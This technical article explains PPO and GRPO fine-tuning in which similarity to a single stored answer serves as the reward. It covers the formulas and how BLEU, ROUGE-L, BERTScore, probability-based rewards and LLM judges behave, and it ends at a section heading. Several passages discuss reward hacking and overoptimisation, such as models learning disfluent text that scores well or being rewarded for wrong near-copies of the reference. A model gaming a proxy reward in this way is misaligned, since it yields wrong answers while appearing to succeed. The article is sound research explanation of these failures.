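# PPO fine-tuning against a single reference answer: proxy rewards, local optima and non-monotonic reward curves

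## PPO fine-tuning with one reference answer per question

Fine-tuning is further training that adapts an existing language model to a task. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) given the tokens before it, and generates an answer by sampling one token at a time from these probabilities. Fine-tuning changes the probabilities by changing the model's weights.

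Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a reinforcement learning method that trains a model by scoring its answers. The model generates an answer, the answer receives a number called the reward, and training makes the answer more probable if the reward was higher than expected and less probable if it was lower. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced the method at OpenAI in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. PPO works with any reward. One simple option needs only a dataset with a single stored answer to each question, called the reference answer, and the reward is a similarity score between the reference and the model's answer. This score is a proxy reward, meaning that it stands in for the quality of the answer but may not match it. For example, a wrong answer that repeats most of the reference's wording may score higher than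 a good answer in different words.

### Two uses of the same stored answer

Suppose the dataset holds the question "Why does ice float?" with the reference answer "Ice is less dense than liquid water." Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to produce that sentence. With $x$ for the question and $y^*$ for the reference answer, whose tokens are $y^*_1, \dots, y^*_n$, SFT maximises

$$\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log \pi_\theta(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_{<t})$$

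where $\pi_\theta(\cdot)$ is the probability that the model with weights $\theta$ gives to token $t$, after the question and the earlier tokens of the reference answer. Every token has the same weight in this sum, as Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, point out. The word "less", on which the whole explanation hangs, counts no more than "is".

Reinforcement learning uses the reference answer only for grading. The model generates its own answer $y$, perhaps "Frozen water has a lower density", and a function $R(y, y^*)$ scores it against the reference answer $y^*$. Training then adjusts the probability of the model's sentence, which is not in the dataset. The file formats of commercial services reflect this difference. According to Microsoft's documentation page *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, a training example ends with a reference answer,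 where an SFT example would end with the assistant's message.

*Self-Questioning Language Models* (Chen, Prabhudesai et al., 2025) describes the general case as a one-step reinforcement learning problem in which the reward traditionally measures how similar the model's answer is to the reference answer. The paper uses "similarity" broadly, to include a program's check that the final number matches. For free-text answers, common choices are BLEU and ROUGE, which count shared words and phrases, and BERTScore, which compares the texts using a neural network's internal representations.

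### One PPO step

Each step starts with a batch of questions. The model samples an answer of $T$ tokens to each question, so the same question can yield different answers. The similarity function then compares each finished answer with its reference answer and returns one number. The usual practice is to assign this number to the last token and zero to all the others. If a sixty-token answer scores 0.4, the reward therefore doesn't show which tokens contributed to the score.

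Before the score enters training, PPO for language models subtracts a KL penalty from it. The penalty needs a frozen copy of the model as it was before this training, the starting model. The reward for token $t$ becomes

$$r_t = \mathbb{1}[t=T]\; R(y, y^*) \;-\; \beta \,\log \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_0(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Here $\mathbb{1}[t=T]$ is 1 at the last token and 0 elsewhere, $y_t$ is the token the model generated at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ denotes the tokens before it. $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the model when it generated the answer, $\pi_0$ is the starting model, and the constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

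If the starting model gave a token probability 0.2 and the model now gives it 0.4, the logarithm of the ratio is about 0.69. With $\beta = 0.04$, the penalty for that token is about 0.028. Fifty such tokens add up to a penalty of about 1.4, which outweighs even the maximum score of 1. A token that has become less probable than it was under the starting model gets a small bonus, but averaged over the model's own answers the term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, which is never negative. According to *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the penalty is meant to limit overoptimisation, in which further training raises the proxy reward while the quality actually wanted falls.

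The next quantity is the advantage: how much better the answer did than expected. The expectation comes from the value model, a second network that reads the question and the answer so far and predicts the reward still to come. Ramamurthy, Sifa and colleagues (2022), in *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing*, who ran PPO on text-overlap scores, build it as a copy of the starting model with a new final layer that outputs a single number. Write $V(s_t)$ for its prediction just before token $t$, with $V = 0$ once the answer is complete. The usual estimate is

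$$\hat A_t = \delta_t + (\gamma\lambda)\,\delta_{t+1} + \dots + (\gamma\lambda)^{T-t}\,\delta_T, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Each $\delta_t$ is the reward at this token plus the new prediction, minus the old prediction. The constants $\gamma$ and $\lambda$, both between 0 and 1, reduce the weight of later $\delta$ terms. When both equal 1, the predictions in the middle cancel, and $\hat A_t$ is the reward collected from token $t$ onward minus $V(s_t)$. In that case, ignoring the KL penalty, if the value model predicted 0.30 at the outset and the answer scored 0.45, the first token has an advantage of +0.15. If the prediction had risen to 0.50 by the tenth token, that token has an advantage of −0.05, even though the answer scored higher than the model first predicted. When the score arrives only at the end, the advantages therefore differ between tokens only because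 the value model's predictions differ. *DeepSeekMath* notes that a score on the last token alone can make it hard to train a value model that is accurate at the other tokens.

The update itself maximises the clipped objective of Schulman and colleagues:

$$L(\theta) = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t \hat A_t,\; \operatorname{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)\Big], \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

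$\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t$ is the average over all tokens in the batch. The ratio $\rho_t$ is the token's probability under the current weights divided by its probability when the model generated it, so it starts at 1. The clip function replaces any ratio below $1-\varepsilon$ or above $1+\varepsilon$ with the nearer limit, where $\varepsilon$ is a small constant, typically 0.2.

For a token with a positive advantage, the objective rises with the token's probability until that probability has grown by 20 per cent, and is then flat. For a token with a negative advantage, the objective rises as the probability falls, until the probability has fallen by 20 per cent. If the probability has moved the wrong way, the minimum is the unclipped term, so the gradient still pushes the probability back.

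PPO uses clipping because it makes several passes over the same batch of answers, and without a limit these passes can ruin the model. On seven simulated robotics tasks, with a scale on which a random policy scores 0 and the best result 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and −0.39 with neither clipping nor a penalty. The second average was negative because one robot did very badly without the limit, and the networks were tiny compared with language models. PPO also updates the value model towards the rewards received before the model generates fresh answers and the cycle repeats. Clipping limits the gain only within a single cycle. Over hundreds of cycles the model could still drift any distance from its starting point, and only the KL penalty keeps it close.

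### GRPO

Most recent experiments with similarity scores use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced. It keeps the sampling and the clipped ratio but drops the value model, which is typically about as large as the model in training and correspondingly expensive. The model generates a group of answers to the same question, and the group supplies the expectation:

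$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

$R_i$ is the score of answer $i$, $G$ is the number of answers in the group (64 in *DeepSeekMath*), and "std" is the standard deviation. All tokens of an answer share one advantage. GRPO moves the KL penalty from the reward to a separate term in the objective, and some later variants omit it. *ReAG* (2025), a system for answering questions about images, drops the penalty as too restrictive, which also removes the need to keep a starting model in memory. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), GRPO also tends to need many more answers per question than PPO, because it compares each answer only with the others in its group.

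Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the differences between similarity scores. Four answers with scores of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 have advantages of about −1.3, −0.4, +0.4 and +1.3, and so do four answers with scores of 0.20, 0.21, 0.22 and 0.23. A difference of one hundredth in word overlap, which may mean nothing, then affects the update as much as a difference of a tenth. Basic PPO keeps the original scale. Findings from GRPO runs about what a score rewards should therefore carry over to PPO fairly well, but findings about noise and stability may not.

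### Why not simply copy the reference answer?

When a good reference answer is available, SFT is simpler than reinforcement learning and takes less compute, so reinforcement learning needs a justification. *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015) gives two that are still cited.

One problem with SFT is exposure bias, a mismatch between training and use. During SFT, the model predicts each token from the correct tokens that precede it in the reference answer. In use, it must continue from its own tokens, including any mistakes. It has never trained on those, so errors can accumulate. Reinforcement learning trains the model on its own output throughout.

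The other is that researchers judged translations and summaries by BLEU or ROUGE over the whole text, but trained models word by word on a different objective. They could not train on BLEU directly with ordinary gradient methods because it is not differentiable. BLEU counts matches in finished text, and a tiny change in the weights shifts probabilities smoothly without changing the count for any given text. Reinforcement learning needs only the score's value, not its gradient. It multiplies the gradient of the answer's log-probability, which does exist, by the score or the advantage.

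Ten years ago, Ranzato and colleagues used REINFORCE, an older and simpler relative of PPO with no clipping. It never converged from random weights, which is unsurprising with a vocabulary of around ten thousand words and a reward only at the end. They therefore trained with SFT first, then applied reinforcement learning from the end of the sentence backwards, adding two or three words at each stage. Compared with SFT alone, ROUGE on news headlines rose from 13.01 to 16.22, BLEU on German–English translation from 17.74 to 20.73, and BLEU on image captions from 27.8 to 29.16. Each of these gains is on the measure used as the reward. On the headline task, the model trained on ROUGE scored only 5.80 on BLEU, another overlap count, compared with 8.16 for the SFT model.

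A third reason is money. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a separate network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. Wang and colleagues count four networks that RLHF with PPO keeps in memory: the model in training, the starting model, the reward model and the value model. BLEU replaces the reward model with a few lines of code. *BLEUBERI* (2025), which trains models with GRPO on BLEU, argues that reference answers are also easy to get, because existing instruction datasets contain them and other language models can generate more. These savings don't show how good the resulting reward is.

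The approach is still in use. *TensorBLEU* (Filipek, 2025) computes BLEU on the GPU so that it doesn't slow down reinforcement learning, cutting the time for 256 answers of 1,024 tokens from 764 to 19 milliseconds. *Reinforced Curriculum Pre-Alignment for Domain-Adaptive VLMs* (2026) applies GRPO to models that answer questions about images. It combines embedding similarity to the stored answer with checks on facts and named entities, then applies a threshold to give a reward of +1 or −1. In *Reward-Decomposed Reinforcement Learning for Immersive Video Role-Playing* (2026), BERTScore against the stored reply is one of four parts of the reward.

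Commercial support has become less consistent. OpenAI's *Graders* lists BLEU, ROUGE and several similar metrics as built-in scoring functions, but the company is retiring these tools, and its *Reinforcement fine-tuning* says the whole fine-tuning platform is closing. Microsoft still listed text-similarity graders for its own service in May 2026.

### Two meanings of "reference"

Papers use "reference" for two unrelated things. One is the stored answer, also called the "ground truth", "target string" or "golden response". The other is the frozen model in the KL penalty, which most papers call the "reference model" or "reference policy" and write as $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. A paper can use both senses within a few lines. For example, *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (2026) adds a "ground-truth reference" to each group of sampled answers and, in the same training objective, penalises distance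 from a "reference policy". Below, "reference answer" means the stored text and "starting model" means the frozen model.

The similarity score rewards the model for moving towards the reference answer's wording, while the KL penalty discourages it from moving far from its original behaviour. Whether the answers improve depends on where the score rewards wrong answers or fails to reward right ones, and on where training stalls and cannot reach better answers that are possible. Another question is whether direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer and computes no explicit score, avoids either problem.

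## What a similarity score measures and what it misses

PPO raises the probability of whatever the score $R(y, y^*)$ favours, so the choice of score decides what the model learns. The options range from a plain comparison of two strings to a verdict from another language model. A small example shows how differently they behave. Let the reference answer be "the drug lowers blood pressure", and suppose the model samples three answers:

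- "The drug raises blood pressure", which is wrong.
- "Blood pressure falls on this drug", which is right.
- "The drug affects the body", which is true but too vague to be useful.

A good reward would put the right answer first and the wrong one last.

### Exact match

Exact match gives 1 if the output and the reference answer are the same string, usually ignoring capitalization and punctuation, and 0 otherwise. All three answers about the drug score 0, so training on this score does not favor the right one.

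Exact match gives a wrong answer a 1 only if the reference itself is wrong, but it can reject correct answers. As *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) points out, "1.6" is just as correct as a reference answer of 8/5, but a string comparison rejects it. Maths training therefore uses programs that parse both expressions and check whether they are equal.

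Such rules work much less well on ordinary language. In *RLPR*, Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025) sampled eight answers per question, had people mark each answer as correct or incorrect, and kept 50 questions from a maths-oriented dataset and 50 from a general one. They then compared different rewards by AUC, the chance that a correct answer gets a higher reward than an incorrect one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The rule-based check reached 0.95 on maths but only 0.61 on general questions, mainly because it missed correct answers that were worded unexpectedly.

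### BLEU

BLEU gives partial credit for shared phrases. Its unit is the n-gram, a run of $n$ consecutive words. The formula, as *BLEUBERI* states it, is

$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP}\cdot\exp\Big(\sum_{n=1}^{4} w_n \log p_n\Big), \qquad \text{BP} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c > r \\ e^{\,1-r/c} & \text{if } c \le r \end{cases}$$

Here $p_n$ is the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in the reference answer. The weights $w_n$ are normally 1/4 each, which makes the exponential a geometric mean of the four shares. An n-gram counts at most as often as it occurs in the reference answer, so repeating "the" more often than that does not raise the score. BP is the brevity penalty, where $c$ is the length of the output and $r$ is the length of the reference answer. Without it, a model could score 1 by producing only the few words it was most likely to get right.

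"The drug raises blood pressure" shares four of its five words and two of its four word pairs with the reference answer, but no three-word sequence. So $p_3$ is zero, which makes the whole score zero. The other two answers also score zero. Most software avoids this by smoothing, which replaces the zero counts with small positive values. Another option is to count only single words and word pairs, which gives the wrong answer 0.63 and each of the others 0.32.

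These zeros arise because BLEU was meant for larger amounts of text. Translation researchers usually pool the counts over a whole test set, where some four-word runs nearly always match, but a reward has to score each answer separately. *Transcribe, Translate, and Optimize* (Dong, Huang and Wang, 2026) trains a speech translation model on sentence-level BLEU against one reference translation and evaluates it with BLEU over the whole test set. The paper also tests chrF++ as the reward. chrF++ counts matching runs of characters as well as words and word pairs, so "lowering" gets some credit where the reference has "lowers". Neither reward was consistently better. The model trained on chrF++ scored 0.08 BLEU points higher on one validation set and 0.21 lower on the other.

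BLEU suits translation fairly well because the source sentence fixes the content and much of the length of the output, which a question doesn't do. *Med-U1* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports an example from training a model on medical questions. The reference answer was a twenty-word sentence saying that the weight ratio of fetus to placenta at term is "about 6:1". The model answered with only the ratio, which the paper prints as "6:01", and received a BLEU score of 0.01.

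The answer's length is a bigger problem than the stray zero. Even a clean "6:1" is one word against the reference's twenty, which makes the brevity penalty $e^{-19}$, less than a hundred-millionth. By contrast, the full reference sentence with only the ratio changed, to 3:1, is wrong but has a BLEU of 0.95. Ignoring punctuation, its n-gram precisions are $p_1 = 19/20$, $p_2 = 18/19$, $p_3 = 17/18$ and $p_4 = 16/17$.

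### ROUGE-L

ROUGE is a family of scores from research on summarisation. ROUGE-L looks for the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest list of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Dividing its length by the length of the output gives a precision $P$, and dividing by the length of the reference answer gives a recall $R$. The usual version combines them with equal weight:

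$$\text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2\,\text{LCS}(y, y^*)}{|y| + |y^*|}$$

where $|y|$ is the number of words in $y$. "The drug raises blood pressure" contains "the drug … blood pressure" in the right order. That is four words out of five on both sides, so the score is $8/10 = 0.80$. In "Blood pressure falls on this drug", the words "blood", "pressure" and "drug" all come from the reference answer, but "drug" has moved to the end. The longest common subsequence is only "blood pressure", and the score is $4/11 \approx 0.36$. "The drug affects the body" shares "the drug" and scores $4/10 = 0.40$.

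| Answer | Quality | Exact match | BLEU, words and pairs only | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The drug lowers blood pressure | right (the reference) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The drug raises blood pressure | wrong | 0 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| The drug affects the body | vague | 0 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| Blood pressure falls on this drug | right | 0 | 0.32 | 0.36 |

Apart from the reference answer, ROUGE-L ranks the answers in exactly the wrong order. Because it allows gaps between matching words, it penalizes a changed word in the middle of a sentence less than BLEU does, and here the changed word determines the meaning. Changing the word order lowers the score a lot, even though it often leaves the meaning the same.

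After the failure with BLEU, Zhang and colleagues switched to the average of ROUGE-L and an exact-match score, and also tried each on its own. They count an answer as correct and give it a reward of +1 if its score exceeds a threshold; otherwise the reward is −1. ROUGE-L alone would still have given the short answer a low score, since "6:1" against a twenty-word sentence gets $2/21$, or about 0.10. A much higher score would have to come from the exact-match part. They describe that as a word-level match with continuous values, so it must be looser than a strict string comparison.

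The threshold removes small, meaningless differences between scores, but it can't correct a wrong ranking. If the reference answer were "The drug lowers blood pressure", a ROUGE-L threshold of 0.40 would give +1 to "The drug raises blood pressure" and −1 to "Blood pressure falls on this drug".

### BERTScore and embedding similarity

The natural remedy is to compare meanings instead of words. BERTScore runs both texts through a neural network that turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that depends on the surrounding words. It then pairs each output token with the most similar token in the reference answer, measuring similarity by the angle between their vectors, and averages these similarities to get a precision. Matching each reference token to its most similar output token gives a recall, and the final score combines the two as in ROUGE-L. "Falls" can now get credit for being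 close to "lowers", and the changed word order matters less.

"Raises" is also close to "lowers", because these networks learn from the contexts in which words occur, and words with opposite meanings occur in much the same contexts. The other four words of the wrong answer match perfectly, so this pair hardly lowers the average. BERTScore should therefore give the right answer more credit than ROUGE-L does, but there is little reason to expect it to penalize the wrong one.

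Embedding similarity turns each whole text into a single vector. This makes the score largely insensitive to length and phrasing, but the vector mostly captures what a text is about. A sentence saying that a drug raises blood pressure can therefore score as similar to one saying that the drug lowers it. Separate fact checks, like those in *Reinforced Curriculum Pre-Alignment for Domain-Adaptive VLMs*, can catch some of what the vector misses.

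A related option is a reranker, a model that search engines use to sort documents by how well they fit a query. Su, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate*, train a model to write peer reviews of scientific papers and use a reranker to measure how close each review is in meaning to an expert's review of the same paper. They rejected BLEU because shared phrases don't capture technical nuance. They also separately check citations against the log of the model's literature searches.

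Comparing vectors instead of words did help in practice. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) reports that models trained on word-overlap scores learned to produce disfluent text that scored well, and that this happened much less with semantic scores. But fluency is an easier test than truth, since a sentence with the wrong verb can be fluent and still false.

### The probability of the reference answer

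Two methods from 2025, VeriFree and RLPR, use the reference answer without comparing it to the model's answer at all. They are designed for models that write out their reasoning $z$ before answering. The training program cuts off the model's own final answer, puts the reference answer in its place, and reads off the probability that the model gives to each of its tokens. In VeriFree, the method of Zhou and colleagues, the reward is the probability of the entire reference answer:

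$$R_{\text{VeriFree}} = \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x, z) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} \pi_\theta(y^*_t \mid x, z, y^*_{<t})$$

The justification goes back to exact match. Suppose that, after a certain piece of reasoning, the model would produce the reference answer on 30 per cent of attempts. Exact match pays 1 on those attempts and 0 on the rest, which averages 0.3. VeriFree pays 0.3 every time. The expected reward is the same, and the noise from sampling the final answer is gone:

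$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,z)}\big[\mathbb{1}\{y=y^*\}\big] = \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x, z)$$

The gradient has two parts. One makes reasoning more probable if it leads the model towards the reference answer. The other makes the reference answer more probable, as SFT does, but is weighted by how probable the answer already was after that reasoning. Zhou and colleagues contrast this weighting with older methods that always give the SFT part full weight. If the model's reasoning concludes that there are 7 apples and the reference answer is 6, those methods still train the model at full weight to write "6" after that reasoning.

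The reward equals exact match on average, so it also gives no credit to correct answers that are worded differently. Zhou and colleagues tested how much this matters by adding equivalent correct answers to a maths dataset, and accuracy improved slightly. That result doesn't carry over to free-text answers, because a number has only a few equivalent forms, while the sentence about the drug has dozens.

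Length is a further problem. If the model gives each token a probability of 0.8, an answer of five tokens gets a reward of 0.33 and an answer of thirty tokens gets about 0.001. Zhou and colleagues kept only questions whose reference answers had fewer than seven tokens. RLPR, the method of Yu and colleagues, replaces the product with the mean:

$$R_{\text{RLPR}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \pi_\theta(y^*_t \mid x, z, y^*_{<t})$$

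In one example, the tokens of a three-token answer have probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9. Replacing the first word with a synonym might raise the first probability to 0.05, which makes the product five times higher but raises the mean only from 0.54 to 0.55. In training, accuracy on TheoremQA, a benchmark of science problems that require a theorem, was 33.5 per cent with the product as the reward and 55.4 per cent with the mean.

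The mean penalizes a single wrong word much less than the product does. Suppose the model's reasoning wrongly concludes that the drug raises blood pressure, and the model then gives the tokens of "the drug lowers blood pressure" invented probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.05, 0.9 and 0.99. With correct reasoning, "lowers" might get 0.9 and the others stay the same. The mean is 0.75 after the wrong reasoning and 0.92 after the right one, while the product is 0.04 and 0.65. A score that drops only slightly for one unexpected synonym also drops only slightly for one wrong word. The mean still ranks the correct reasoning higher here, which ROUGE-L failed to do, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation would restore some of the contrast.

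RLPR also subtracts the score that the reference answer gets with no reasoning, and limits the result to between 0 and 1. Without the subtraction, any reasoning would earn a high reward when the reference answer is easy to guess from the question.

Both methods improved models on tests that grade correctness, so their gains are not limited to the reward. Zhou and colleagues used VeriFree to raise an eight-billion-parameter model from 59.8 to 67.2 per cent on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, compared with 65.9 for training with a judge model. Yu and colleagues report an average over seven benchmarks of 53.6 for RLPR, 52.6 for rule-based checking and 49.4 for VeriFree. They reran VeriFree on a different base model from the one Zhou and colleagues used.

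All of these are exam questions with definite answers. When the model answers an open question directly, there is no reasoning to vary, so the reward is the same whatever the model samples, and the approach reduces to a weighted form of SFT.

### A language model as judge

A language model can also read the question, the reference answer and the output, and decide whether the output is correct. A capable judge would easily grade the three answers about the drug correctly, because it can distinguish "falls", which agrees with "lowers", from "raises", which doesn't. Counting shared words can't make that distinction.

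Researchers often use small judges in training because the judges have to score thousands of answers. Yu and colleagues tested one with 1.5 billion parameters, fine-tuned to compare answers with references. On their human-labelled answers to general questions, it reached an AUC of 0.69, not far above the rule-based check's 0.61. On maths it was slightly worse than the rules (0.92 against 0.95). It often misunderstood complex answers or gave its verdict in a form the program couldn't read. The mean-probability reward did better on both sets, by at least 20 per cent on general questions, even when it came from a model with only half a billion parameters. The size of the advantage is uncertain, because Yu and colleagues were testing their own method and used only 100 questions in all.

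Judges also have preferences unrelated to correctness. Gehrmann lists findings that they favour longer and more confident answers, attend to style over content, and change their verdict with the order of the answers. He notes that judges do better with a reference answer than without one. But the judge must still decide whether two differently worded texts agree, and training will push the model towards answers the judge wrongly accepts. Zhou and colleagues say one reason to avoid judges is this vulnerability to reward hacking, in which a model gets a high reward without the intended behaviour. Another reason, from Su and colleagues, is that different judge models and prompts produce inconsistent rewards for the same text.

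Adding a second judge may not help much if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Gehrmann asked several language models whether summaries were faithful to their source articles and compared their answers with human ratings. Two of the strongest models gave the same answer on 89 per cent of summaries, while human raters agreed with each other on 73 per cent. But the two models matched the human ratings less well than an older model trained specifically on such ratings.

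The judge-based training that Zhou and colleagues used for comparison also deducts up to 0.5 from the reward when the answer's length differs from the reference answer's, so the reward still depends partly on a crude measure of similarity.

### How often BLEU agrees with people

*BLEUBERI* contains the most direct measurement of how often a similarity score fails on real answers, which invented examples cannot show. The researchers used a sample of 889 questions from Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The sample excluded ties and very short or long texts. Since the site has no reference answers, the researchers had nine language models write them. For each question, they computed the BLEU score of both answers against the reference and checked whether the person had preferred the higher-scoring answer.

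| Method of choosing the better answer | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| Learned reward model, 27 billion parameters | 77.6% |
| Learned reward model, 8 billion parameters | 76.7% |
| BLEU, five references from different models | 74.2% |
| BLEU, one reference from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o | over 72% |
| BLEU, one reference from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.5% |
| Always the longer answer | 65.1% |
| BLEU, one reference from Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 60.9% |

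The paper's introduction gives 75.6 per cent for the larger reward model. Chance agreement would be 50 per cent. With 889 questions, each figure has a margin of error of about three points, so BLEU with five references is roughly level with the reward models. ROUGE-L and BERTScore, with one reference from Claude, did about as well as BLEU. Averaging BLEU with a reward model's score gave better agreement than either alone, which suggests the two make different mistakes.

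The single-reference rows are the relevant ones for training with one reference answer per question. The source of the reference matters more than the number of references. Replacing a very weak model's reference with a strong model's adds more than eleven points, while going from one good reference to five adds about two. Picking the longer answer would have worked better than using the very weak model's references.

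Gemini 2.5 Pro is a strong model, so its result needs another explanation. Its references were on average 4.5 times as long as the answers they were used to score, compared with 1.6 times for Claude's. Across the reference models, the gap in length between references and answers correlated with agreement at −0.78. *BLEUBERI* suggests that in long texts the many unmatched phrases outweigh the informative ones.

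The brevity penalty probably contributes too. Against a reference of 450 words, an answer of 100 words has a penalty factor of 0.030 and an answer of 120 words has 0.064, so the longer answer scores about twice as high if the phrases in both match the reference equally well. With a very long reference, choosing the answer with the higher BLEU score is not so different from choosing the longer answer.

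When BLEU agreed with people, the matching phrases often came from facts and layout. One question asked for the world population in 2000, in Ukrainian and in English. The preferred answer shared the figure 6.1 and the language headings with the reference and scored 0.18, while the other gave a wrong figure and scored 0.10. In a larger sample of about 18,000 questions, BLEU came closest to the reward models on writing and code and did poorly on maths and reasoning, where equivalent expressions can be written quite differently.

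### Why agreement on existing answers is not enough

These figures are better than BLEU's reputation suggests, and they make BLEU a reasonable candidate for a reward. They don't show that BLEU remains a good measure once a model is trained to maximize it.

The length baseline, which picks the longer answer, agrees with people 65 per cent of the time, well above chance. Yet a model rewarded for the number of words it wrote would probably not keep improving. Longer answers on Chatbot Arena tend to be better because they contain more useful content. Training on length would produce long answers without that content, and the correlation would disappear.

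The same thing can happen with overlap. None of the Arena answers came from a model trained on BLEU against these references, so the phrases they share with the references are mostly a by-product of getting the facts and the format right. Training reinforces high-scoring answers whatever the reason for the score, including answers that were rare or absent when the researchers measured agreement. If nobody in a sample writes "The drug raises blood pressure", ROUGE-L's score of 0.80 for that wrong answer doesn't lower the measured agreement. Once a model in training produces it, the model is rewarded for the error. If training continues in this direction, it leads to overoptimisation.

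The Arena test compares answers from two different models, which may differ widely in quality, whereas GRPO compares several answers from one model, where the differences are smaller and harder to judge. The test also uses only which score is higher, while PPO uses the size of the difference. A score could therefore match human preferences on every pair and still give a trivial improvement far too large an advantage.

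*BLEUBERI* trained the same model with references from five language models and tested whether references with higher human agreement produced better trained models. The correlation was 0.34. The paper calls this moderately strong, but with only five points it is indistinguishable from no relationship.

Gehrmann argues that evaluation metrics, which measure how good a model's text is, and reward models, which do so in order to train the model, are the same kind of thing. Both take a text and return a number that should match human judgement, and both can give high scores for features that merely accompany quality. Yet fewer than 10 per cent of citations cross between the two research fields.

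Gehrmann tested a 2022 translation metric with 550 million parameters on a benchmark where reward models have to pick the better of two translations. The metric chose correctly in 86 per cent of cases from English into Chinese, compared with 80 per cent for GPT-4o, but in only 59 per cent from Chinese into English, compared with 77 per cent for GPT-4o. The experiment shows that older metrics are worth including in the comparison, but it does not show that they are better.

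Similarity scores are where the two fields overlap most, since BLEU and ROUGE were metrics long before anyone used them as rewards. A metric can reliably give the better of two systems a higher average and still be unreliable for single answers, where errors don't cancel out. Gehrmann notes that reliability at one level doesn't always come with reliability at the other. Translation research often used BLEU to compare systems, but PPO training against a single reference needs a score that is reliable for each answer.

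Gehrmann opposes merging the fields completely because of Goodhart's law, which says that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. Anyone who trains on ROUGE-L therefore needs a different measure to find out whether the training worked, preferably one that doesn't depend on the same reference answers.

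## How the score shifts the model's probabilities

Because PPO uses the similarity score only as a number, a wrong answer with a high score has the same effect on the model as a right answer with the same score.

### The policy gradient

Take one question $x$, and write $R(y)$ for the similarity between an answer $y$ and the reference answer. Leaving the KL penalty aside for now, training tries to raise the expected score, which is the sum over all possible answers of probability times score:

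$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, R(y)$$

A change in the weights changes the probabilities but not the scores, so the gradient is $\sum_y R(y)\,\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. There are far too many possible answers to compute this sum. The way around it is the identity $\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta = \pi_\theta \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$, the chain rule for logarithms, which turns the sum into an average over answers that the model samples:

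$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

Moving the weights in the direction $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ makes $y$ more probable. Each sampled answer moves the weights in its own direction, by an amount proportional to its score.

This seems to make every answer with a positive score more probable, which is impossible because the probabilities must sum to 1. In fact the average of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ over the model's own answers is the gradient of that sum, which is zero. If every answer scored 0.7, the effects would cancel on average, and Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, make the same point about a constant reward of 1. It is therefore possible to subtract any number $b$ that doesn't depend on the answer:

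$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[(R(y)-b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

When $b$ is the expected score, $R(y)-b$ is the advantage. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that subtracting $b$ reduces the noise from small samples. Under this formula, training raises the probability of answers that score above $b$ and lowers the probability of the rest.

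Now suppose that the starting model always answers the question about the drug with one of four sentences, and that the reward is ROUGE-L. The probabilities are invented:

- "The drug raises blood pressure", the wrong near-copy: probability 0.20, score 0.80.
- "Blood pressure falls on this drug", the right paraphrase: probability 0.50, score 0.36.
- "The drug lowers blood pressure", the reference answer: probability 0.05, score 1.
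- "The drug affects the body", the vague answer: probability 0.25, score 0.40.

The expected score is 0.49. The near-copy is above it and the right paraphrase is below it, so training favours the error.

The size of each push also depends on how often the model gives the answer. A model computes its probabilities from numbers called logits, and raising an answer's logit makes it more probable relative to the others. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) shows that if each option has its own logit, gradient ascent changes that logit at a rate equal to the option's probability times its advantage. That rate is $0.20 \times 0.31 \approx +0.062$ for the near-copy but only $0.05 \times 0.51 \approx +0.025$ for the reference answer. The paraphrase's logit falls fastest, at −0.064. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level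 Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, derive that the logarithm of the ratio of two answers' probabilities changes at the difference between these rates. So at first the wrong near-copy becomes even more probable relative to the reference answer, even though the reference scores higher.

### Which words get the credit

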